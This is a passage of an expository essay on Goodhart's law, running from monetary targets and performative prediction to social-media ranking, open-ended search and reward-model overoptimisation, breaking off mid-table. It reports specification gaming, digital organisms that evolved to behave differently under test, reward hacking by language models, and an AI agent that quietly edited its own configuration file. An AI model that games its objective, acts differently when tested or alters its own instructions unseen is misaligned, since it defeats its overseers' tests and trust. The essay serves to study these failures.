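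Over the next two years the broad money supply grew by roughly a quarter a year, much faster than the old relationship implied. Banks competing for deposits had raised the interest they paid, so higher interest rates no longer did much to discourage people from holding money. At times companies could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan with another, which increased the money supply without anyone spending more. Other policies depended on similar regularities. According to the Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* (1983), even a target for credit relied in practice on a workably stable relationship between money and income.

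In a retrospective that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart accepted that the oil shock, inflation and property crash of 1973–74 might have weakened such relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that authorities had chosen as targets. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

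The pattern is suggestive but has other possible explanations. Britain changed its banking rules when it began to rely on the relationship, so the new rules may have caused much of the breakdown. The regressional effect may also have contributed, because officials tend to choose a target whose past record looks unusually stable.

In a 1976 paper, the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect such failures. Economists now call his argument the Lucas critique. People base their decisions partly on what they expect, and their expectations depend on policy. A relationship estimated under one policy may therefore change when the policy does.

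The relationship between inflation and unemployment is a standard example. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of *unexpected* inflation, because firms mistake rising prices for rising demand and hire more workers. As long as people expect 2% inflation, unemployment will be 4% in years when inflation is 4%. A government that extends this pattern will expect 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 3%. But if it keeps inflation at 6%, people will come to expect 6%, and unemployment will return to 5%.

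The government was wrong because it extrapolated from old data, but an economist who knew how people form expectations could have forecast the return to 5%. Lucas concluded that economists should model how people make decisions, since those models might still hold after a policy change.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence their own outcomes in this way. Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys it. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$. They define two kinds of good model:

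$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so refitting it to those data changes nothing. Finding the optimal model requires judging each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

An example adapted from the paper shows how the stable and optimal settings can differ. The parcel company predicts whether customers will be at home. It tells customers who are usually in that their probability of being at home is $0.5+\theta$. A more confident message persuades some of them to wait, so the true probability is $0.7+0.2\theta$. The probabilities are reversed for customers who are usually out. The stable setting is $\theta=0.25$, where the company predicts 75% and 75% are at home. The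 optimal setting is $\theta=1/3$, where it predicts 83% but only 77% are at home. The optimal model exaggerates, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration makes customers' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict. An objective that rewards only accuracy can therefore reward a model for changing people's behaviour.

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced, deploying it and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if

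$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model, meaning that changing the model by a distance $d$ shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon d$. The strong convexity $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Shifting the data by some distance therefore moves the best-fitting model by at most $\beta/\gamma$ times that distance. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the models converge if this factor is below 1.

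In the paper's simplest example, the model is a single number. We can think of it as a forecast of daily orders, in thousands. The company sends more vans where it forecasts more orders, and better service attracts customers, so actual orders are

$$y = 1 + \varepsilon\theta.$$

With squared error as the loss, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, and the best new forecast is the last number of orders. If $\varepsilon=0.5$, a first forecast of 1,000 brings 1,500 orders. Forecasting 1,500 then brings 1,750 orders, the next round brings 1,875, and the sequence settles at 2,000. If $\varepsilon=1.5$, the same first forecast brings 2,500 orders, then 4,750, then 8,125, and orders keep growing until the company runs out of vans or customers.

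There may also be no stable point. Suppose all drivers stay home when the forecast probability of a traffic jam is at least one half and go out when it is lower. A forecast repeatedly retrained on the resulting traffic then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues also tried retraining in a simulation based on real credit data, in which loan applicants adjusted their records to look safer. In a version with two adjustable features, retraining settled close to the optimum when adjusting was hard, but kept swinging back and forth when it was easy. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee of settling disappears if any assumption fails, though retraining can still settle without it.

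Nor does settling mean that the result is good. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that retraining can settle at the worst possible model. Their example can describe a company deciding how much service $\theta$ to give the outlying estates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Orders from the estates are $z=0.75\theta$, because people order less when service is poor, and the profit is $\theta z-\theta^2/2$. At every review the company treats the latest orders as fixed and sets service to the level that would maximise profit, which is $\theta=z$. It therefore cuts service by a quarter each time:

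| Review | Service | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 |

Each cut is the best response to the latest data, and each one lowers the actual profit. The sensitivity is 0.75, well within the limit for settling, so the company's forecasts become more accurate as the service disappears. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models must lie within a certain distance of each other, but in cases like this one that bound is too loose to be informative.

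### A recommender that changes its user's taste

The goal can also suffer when a test includes people's reactions but gets their strength wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated this with a recommender that shows its user one item per round for 100 rounds. Each item $x_t$ is a number, and the user's intrinsic taste is $u=0.2$. The user's current taste is an average of that intrinsic taste and everything seen so far:

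$$u_t = \frac{a\,u + x_1 + \dots + x_t}{a+t}.$$

A large $a$ means that the user's taste is hard to shift. After each item the user indicates whether the next one should be higher or lower, and the recommender moves by $\omega/t$ in that direction. The satisfaction from an item is

$$\frac{1}{10^{-5} + (u_t-x_t)^2}.$$

The developer's test uses the user's exact intrinsic taste but assumes $a=50$, while the real user has $a=5$. After ten items, intrinsic taste makes up 83% of current taste in the test but only 33% for the real user.

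El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of $\omega$ at random and found a correlation of 0.8 between the test score and real satisfaction. The value that did best in the test, $\omega=0.19$, scored 61,099 there but 986 with the real user. The best value for the real user was $\omega=0.31$, which scored 56,539. Choosing the top performer in the test therefore lost about 98% of the satisfaction the user could have had.

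The feedback alone did not cause this loss. With the right value of $a$, the test score and the real score would have been the same function, and the search would have found $\omega=0.31$. The damage came from underestimating how easily the user's taste would shift. (Even the "real" score is a questionable goal, because it counts users as satisfied when they like what the recommender has taught them to like.)

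The errors in the simulation looked heavy-tailed, and heavy-tailed errors can make further optimisation harmful. But some of that tail probably came from the satisfaction formula, which can turn small differences in taste into enormous differences in score even without feedback. An item that matches the user's taste perfectly earns 100,000, while one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. They claim only that feedback might cause heavy tails, and their theorems for independent errors do not cover this case.

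The forecast of daily orders gives a simpler reason why feedback might produce heavy tails. When $\varepsilon$ is below 1, orders settle at $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ thousand. Suppose schedules differ in how much feedback they cause, with $\varepsilon$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Orders settle above $x$ thousand if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $1-1/x$, which has probability $1/x$. One schedule in ten leads to more than 10,000 orders a day, and one in a hundred to more than 100,000. This is a power-law tail, although $\varepsilon$ never exceeds 1. A test on old records would predict 1,000 orders for every schedule, so its errors would have the same heavy tail.

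In a real city the tail would end somewhere, because the number of customers is limited. A search that uses old records will not particularly favor schedules with strong feedback, since they score no better than the others. But if the search uses live counts, and feedback raises those counts, it will select for strong feedback and any harm that comes with it.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The best-known worry about such effects concerns social media. Platforms rank posts largely by *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger on a post. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this proxy with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's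 algorithm had chosen for each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with the chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
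| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement had some value as a proxy. But they liked the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the latest political tweets from accounts they followed.

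Milli and colleagues registered five hypotheses before collecting the data and report support for four. They correctly predicted more partisan and hostile tweets, and worse feelings about the other political side. They assumed that platforms select for whatever brings people back, so they predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious. That hypothesis failed because readers felt more of all four emotions. The researchers had also expected the tweets themselves to express more happiness, but the significant increases they report are in anger, sadness and anxiety.

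The researchers predicted most of the directions correctly without access to Twitter's internal data, which is evidence that people can sometimes foresee what an objective will do. However, they had years of research on engagement, and the algorithm was already in use. An engineer trying to predict the same effects before the first engagement-based feed existed would have had much less information.

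The study can't show how the ranking changed Twitter over time, because it compared two feeds at a single moment. If the algorithm had already taught people to write angrier tweets or follow angrier accounts, the chronological feed would contain those changes too, and the comparison would understate the total effect. But the long-term effects may be small. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other political side. Those experiments couldn't detect changes in what people write either. The Twitter study's participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally.

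A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), proposes a specific feedback loop. It studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Users' stated values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15 on average). The paper suggests that people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm treats those replies as strong evidence of interest and shows them more of the same. The data fit this explanation, especially for Democrats, but the study did not test whether the loop causes the mismatch.

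Changing the objective could also have side effects. Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each user said they wanted to see, which reduced anger and hostility. But hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

### When the response helps

People's responses can also make outcomes more predictable, because a response that opposes a change reduces the effect of a mistake. Suppose the parcel company raises its prices when it forecasts more orders, so that each forecast order deters half an order. In the earlier formula $\varepsilon$ is now $-0.5$, and orders settle at about 667 a day. If the engineer has underestimated the basic demand by 100 orders, orders settle only about 67 higher. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, they would have settled 200 higher, because the response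 would have reinforced the change and magnified the mistake.

An opposing response also has to be moderate for the forecasts to settle. If each forecast order deters one and a half actual orders, the company forecasts 1,000 and gets none, so it next forecasts none and gets 1,000, and so on. Delays can cause similar swings even when the response is weaker, because the company may still be correcting for a problem that has already passed.

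The environment's response can also make up for something the objective omits. If customers who receive wet parcels start to order elsewhere, the parcel count falls, so the scheduler can deliver more parcels by keeping them dry, even though its objective doesn't mention dryness. This protects only people whose reactions affect the count. It doesn't protect bus passengers stuck behind a parked van, because they have no orders to withdraw. And if customers take a year to leave, a scheduler that optimizes only one day ahead will not account for their leaving.

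Monetary policymakers eventually began using people's responses in this way. Britain has had a target for inflation itself since 1992. If firms and workers believe the central bank will meet the target, they set prices and wages accordingly, which makes the target easier to meet.

A developer can plan for a harmful response, even a strong one, if she can model it. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the data respond to the model, and then choosing the model that does best given that response. In the example of the estates, the company could try two levels of service and learn that orders are three quarters of service. It would then know that its actual profit is $0.25\theta^2$ and restore the service instead of cutting it. Miller and colleagues also show that when the response is a simple linear shift, finding the best model can remain an easy optimisation problem however strong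 the response is.

The method works only if the company can observe the response before too much harm is done, and if the response stays the same long enough to be useful. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That may be reasonable for a small price change in a large city, but it is doubtful for drivers who remember last month's schedules and have learned to get around them. A trial in one district could also mislead, because some responses appear only when the whole city uses the system. For instance, a trader might redesign his packaging to suit the parcel count if every delivery depended on it, but he would not do so for a single district.

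## Open-ended settings, where outcomes cannot be listed beforehand

A trader who splits one order into six parcels to suit the scheduler creates a kind of outcome that was not in the company's records. Other people may build on his idea, for example by selling boxes in the right size or offering to split orders for small shops. Until now, the engineer has had a list of possible outcomes too long to check, but here she can't write the list at all, because some outcomes depend on things nobody has invented yet. Researchers call such settings *open-ended*, and their usual examples are biological evolution, science and technology.

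### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or strategies for a game. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts predicts a later one, number $T$. Her expected loss $E[\ell(t,T)]$ measures how wrong that prediction is on average.

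The system is *novel* if, for an observer who stops learning at any point, every later artifact is followed at some stage by one that she would predict even less well:

$$\forall t,\;\forall T>t,\;\exists T'>T:\quad E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the series always improves her predictions of what is still to come:

$$\forall T,\;\forall t<t'<T:\quad E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)].$$

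A television that shows random noise is not novel, because once the observer has learned what the noise is like on average, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to new and unrelated patterns, it becomes novel but stops being learnable, because past patterns don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended, meaning both novel and learnable, also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from it, and an alien who already knows everything about flight would find nothing new in it.

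An open-ended system may be easy or hard to supervise step by step, because the definition does not fix how well an observer can predict the next artifact. Suppose an observer who has seen $t$ artifacts predicts the $T$-th with a loss of $1-t/T$, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 a useless one. After 100 artifacts, her loss is 0.01 for the next artifact, 0.5 for the 200th and 0.9 for the 1,000th. If she keeps watching until she has seen 900, her loss for the 1,000th falls to 0.1. Both conditions hold, so the system is open-ended, even though her predictions of the next artifact keep getting better. A loss of $1-2^{t^2-T^2}$ also meets both conditions, but in that case even the next artifact soon becomes almost impossible to predict.

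### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-ended AI systems are inherently unpredictable, and that developers must address the risks before deploying them. They start from the novelty condition and assume that a lower loss means the observer gave the artifact a higher probability. It follows that for any future artifact there is a later one to which she gives a lower probability. (For averages this step isn't quite valid. Suppose the observer gives one artifact a probability of 0.5, and another either 0.95 or 0.1 with equal chance. Under the usual logarithmic measure the second has the higher average loss, but it also has the higher average probability.)

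This derivation replaces losses with probabilities, but it mostly restates the definition of novelty, which already means that an observer who has stopped learning will predict later artifacts less well. It also doesn't show how unpredictable a system is. If we multiply every loss in the first example by 0.01, both conditions still hold, but no artifact is ever hard to predict. Whether the argument applies to a particular AI system is an empirical question.

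Sheth and colleagues point out that when a system optimises a fixed reward, observers can at least expect high-reward behaviour to be more likely than low-reward behaviour. This was the one forecast people could still make about Deep Blue. They can't rely on it for open-ended systems, which have no fixed objective.

They also give a formula for how a safety certificate can fail. Let $h(A)$ be the harm an artifact does and $M_t$ what the observer has learned by time $t$. Her estimate of the risk from a future artifact is $R_t(A_{t'}) = E[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$, and she accepts risks up to a threshold $\epsilon$. The certificate fails if there are times $t<t'<t^*$ such that

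$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

For example, a developer might estimate in January that a system's March output will be safe enough but its December output won't. In Sheth and colleagues' formula, both estimates use what she knows in January, so she already has a reason not to extend her approval to December. The formula does not cover the worse case, in which she wrongly estimates in January that the December output will be safe enough.

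Novelty does not imply harm either. A system that composes increasingly strange dance tunes could meet both conditions without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept this for a parallel formula about human values, which they call "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone".

Their practical worry is still reasonable, because a system that changes after a test may no longer behave as it did in the test. They cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts and computers. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. An approval based on the original file would have been out of date after the first night. In another, less relevant example, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. This seems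 to be a memory fault and has little to do with producing new things.

### Which systems are open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues apply their definition to four kinds of AI system:

| System | What it produces | Open-ended for a human observer? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Strategies that improve as it plays against itself | Yes for expert players, but only within Go |
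| AdA, an agent trained on a range of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world | New skills | For about a month of training |
| POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with agents that cross them | Courses and agents | Until the agents can cross every possible terrain |
| Language models trained on fixed data | Text | No, if the observer can model the training data |

AdA and POET stop producing novelty largely because their environments run out of it. With a richer set of tasks and a larger neural network, AdA could probably have kept producing novelty for longer than a month. This supports the link between complexity and unpredictability, since the richness of the environment limits how long a system can keep producing surprises.

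Language models are harder to classify once they act as agents, because developers retrain them on new data and the models also respond to whatever they encounter. The argument from fixed data is therefore no longer enough to classify them. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studied AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The users whose agents produced the most novelty had wanted novelty from the start, and one of them worried about conversations going round in circles and "eventually producing nothing new". At least some of the novelty therefore seems to come from people. *TerraLingua* (2026) offers a way to test this more systematically by tracking novelty in simulated populations of agents while varying their personalities and resources.

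Researchers also disagree about how to define open-ended learning. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that no rigorous definition exists yet. It proposes one based on whether continual improvement requires an agent to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not shrink to zero.

Sheth and colleagues concede that fully open-ended AI systems are not yet widely deployed. But a system that isn't open-ended can still produce outcomes that nobody could list beforehand. The parcel scheduler, for example, optimizes one fixed number, but the traders, drivers and customers around it keep coming up with new ways to act.

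### Acting through incentives

Someone who runs an open-ended search has less direct control over its products than the parcel company has over its schedules. Ecoffet and colleagues call the designer's goal the *ideal objective* and the objective given to the search the *explicit incentives*. If the search produces agents that can learn, there is a third level, the *agent incentives*, which the agents themselves pursue.

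In ordinary optimisation, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. A developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is usually a guess about which conditions will lead to useful inventions. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't design the products. They suggest that this indirectness may make safety problems harder than in ordinary optimisation.

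Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if someone had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which on its face has nothing to do with intelligence. Evolution eventually produced agents that want food, sex and many other things that led to surviving children in their ancestors' environment. These agents also invented birth control, and in rich countries more of them now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Someone who knew the explicit incentive perfectly but had never seen a human would have found it very hard to predict any of this.

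Ecoffet and colleagues see an advantage in the gap between what evolution rewarded and what people want. If people had devoted everything to reproduction, they would have optimised away justice, art and most other things they value. A designer might therefore want agents that outgrow the incentives that produced them. But people judge the human outcome by values that evolution and culture gave them, so they would probably have approved of the outcome even if they had ended up with quite different values. A designer whose values come from somewhere else cannot count on approving of what the agents come to value.

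Evolution is also a disputable guide to AI. Life on Earth is a single example, and biologists disagree about how much of it was chance. Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution started again, intelligence like ours would probably not appear, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence so far as nuanced. No one supervised evolution, whereas a developer can stop the process, inspect the agents and change the incentives. Genes also build a brain that learns from experiences they don't control, while a developer who trains a neural network adjusts the network itself. Evolution shows that the gap between explicit and agent incentives can be large, but these differences may make the gap smaller in AI, so evolution is poor evidence of its likely size there.

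### Surprises in simulated evolution

Researchers have run small versions of evolution on computers for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and hoped to see limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. A tall body stores energy that turns into speed as it falls, and the score counted that speed. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

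Charles Ofria wanted to stop the replication rate from rising in a population of digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Rates stayed level at first, then rose. Ofria found that he had used the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. He then made the test inputs random, as they were in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The earlier tests had failed because they decided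 which organisms survived, so selection acted on how the organisms behaved in them.

In the third case, Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a large collection of gaits that a six-legged robot could fall back on if it was damaged. Their program looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They thought no gait could fill the category in which no foot touched the ground, but the program found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers had a complete list of categories, but they couldn't predict from it what the search would find for each one.

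These accounts don't show how common such results are, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as "greatest hits". Readers may also underestimate how surprising the results were, since a fall looks like an obvious way to gain speed once someone has pointed it out. In most cases the researchers could explain the result afterwards, which fits the idea that open-ended systems are surprising but learnable.

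The simulated worlds were very simple compared with a city, so even simple environments can produce surprises. Complexity may matter more for how easily people can fix the resulting problems. Sims could easily change a rule and rerun his simulation, but even in small worlds one fix was not always enough. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, the program then violated another physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration. Current language models also find loopholes of this kind, but in environments that are much harder to reset.

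### Deceptive objectives

An objective can lead a search away from the right outcome even when it rewards exactly that outcome, unlike the objectives discussed so far, which reward the wrong one. Researchers call such objectives *deceptive*.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, demonstrated this with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network controlled its movements. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks. In one version of the experiment, it favoured robots that finished close to the goal. In another, called *novelty search*, it favoured robots that finished in places where few others had. The novelty of a finishing point $x$ was its average distance from the $k$ nearest finishing points $\mu_i$ among current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

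$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

In a third version the algorithm chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

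The hard maze has dead ends near the goal. A robot stuck in one of them scores better than a robot that has set off along the real route, which at first leads away from the goal. The search that rewards closeness to the goal therefore discards the more promising robots. Novelty search keeps them because they finish somewhere new. In the medium maze both methods always reached the goal, but the search for closeness had to test about three times as many robots (56,334 on average, against 18,274 for novelty search).

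Later experiments also found that novelty search needed fewer tests than the search for closeness. In the hard maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), the averages were 28,493 and 73,643. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that adding human guidance made novelty search three to four times faster, which suggests that people can recognise some useful intermediate steps that a score misses.

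Lehman and Stanley had a precise objective, and a robot could get the top score only by reaching the goal. They still could not have worked out the route from the score. The score itself was also hard to predict, though for a thermostat or a chess program it is the easiest thing to predict. Anyone who expected the robots to reach the top score in the hard maze would have been wrong in 37 of 40 runs.

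Deception can also protect people, because a harmful optimum does no damage if the search always gets stuck before reaching it. This weakens the search premise, which assumes that optimisation reaches the highest-scoring outcomes wherever they are. But the protection depends on the search method. In the hard maze, a different rule for choosing parents raised the number of successful runs from 3 to 39, with the same robot and goal. If the parcel company gives its scheduler a better search method, it may get schedules that the old method could never reach, even though the objective has not changed.

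Novelty search is not a general solution. In a maze with two outer walls removed, robots could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and they learned little about the maze. Lehman and Stanley also had to choose how to measure novelty. They used the robot's finishing position, which suited a task about reaching a place. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. They warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than using an objective.

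### Foxes, toads and outcomes that recur

Open-ended processes also reach similar outcomes independently, a pattern biologists call *convergent evolution*. Flight evolved separately in insects, ancient reptiles, birds and mammals, with a different wing structure each time. Simulated soft-bodied creatures have evolved opposing pairs of muscles and stiff, bone-like supports, although their programmers specified neither. Someone who understood the advantages of flight might have predicted that animals would evolve it, but could hardly have predicted specific structures such as feathers.

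An experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 shows that some results of evolution are repeatable and others depend on chance. He put the same species of bacterium into twelve flasks and let the populations evolve separately under identical conditions. All twelve came to grow faster, but only one evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its flask when oxygen was present, and this took more than 30,000 generations.

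Ecoffet and colleagues think higher-level regularities may exist in the form of *attractors*, which are outcomes that a search tends to reach from many different starting points. To look for them, a researcher could run a search for a while, copy it, let the copies continue with different random choices and measure how far apart they end up. If the copies still share some feature, she can predict that feature without knowing the details. This method requires a system that she can copy, so she could not use it on a city.

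People can also reshape what an open-ended process has already produced. Starting in 1959, Soviet geneticists bred only the tamest foxes in each generation. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, breeders can make foxes tame in only 30 generations. The geneticists got the tameness they selected for, but they couldn't predict every trait that would come with it. Some of their foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats, which nobody had selected for, although farm foxes may already have carried some of these traits before the experiment began.

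In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. Similarly, an attempt to increase honey production in Brazil led to the "killer bees" that later spread through much of the Americas. The fox breeders kept their animals in cages, saw every generation and chose which ones bred, but nobody could control the toads' breeding or call them back after their release.

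Failed releases are probably also better known than successful ones. In the 1920s, Australian scientists imported a South American moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun millions of hectares of farmland. They first checked that the caterpillars would not eat crops. Within about a decade the moth had destroyed most of the cactus, and it did little harm in Australia, which has no native cacti. People later released it on Caribbean islands, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks rare native cacti. The scientists had correctly predicted what the moth would eat, but the harm it does depends on which plants grow where it lives.

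## What experiments and incidents show

The scientists who brought the cactus moth to Australia tested what it would eat before they released it, so we can compare their forecast with the result. Few accounts of surprising AI behaviour include such a forecast. Without one, we can't easily tell whether the behaviour was unpredictable or whether nobody had tried to predict it. To judge an experiment or incident, we need to know what the system optimised, how complex its environment was, what people predicted and what happened.

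### Smooth curves

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported that Goodhart's law can follow a smooth curve. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then used the smaller models' scores to select a language model's answers. Each smaller model's score served as a proxy for the large model's score, which was the goal.

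In the simplest method, called best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-$n$ it depends only on $n$:

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

The average gain in the goal score was close to

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

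where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers fitted for each proxy. The derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. Suppose a proxy works best at $n=100$, where $d$ is 1.9. By this formula, choosing from 1,000 answers keeps 92% of the peak gain, choosing from 60,000 keeps 56%, and the gain runs out at about five million.

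The researchers chose the formula after seeing results only for $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to 60,000. This was a weaker test than the increase in $n$ suggests, because $d$ grew only from 2.4 to 3.2.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. This peak is harder to forecast than the one for best-of-$n$ because $\alpha/\beta$ is in an exponent. If the true ratio is 3 and a developer estimates 3.3, the predicted peak is 10% too far out for best-of-$n$ but 35% too far out for reinforcement learning.

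Unexpectedly, the larger language model did not exploit the proxy sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and their extrapolations of it were too low. The goal was therefore easier to forecast than the proxy score, unlike in the case of Deep Blue, where the score was the easiest thing to forecast.

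These curves describe a simple setting where a model writes a single answer and affects nothing else. They predict an average, so a developer can't use them to predict what will be wrong with the answers past the peak. Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also requires measurements of the goal.

Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that skip the reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human feedback. If a developer trains the proxy on $M$ comparisons between answers and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that in their model the gain is at most

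$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the goal scores and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. With $p=0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the second term limits the gain to about $4.2\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only 12%, to $4.7\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues tested the general form of this law with a 70-billion-parameter model as the goal, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They conclude that $K$ should grow roughly with the logarithm of $M$, which gives developers a rule for when to stop. But their theory assumes that goal scores follow a bell curve, and it gives an upper limit on a developer's gains but not on her losses.

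### Sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found much less smooth changes. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured both the proxy and the goal.

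| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks do worse on the goal? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
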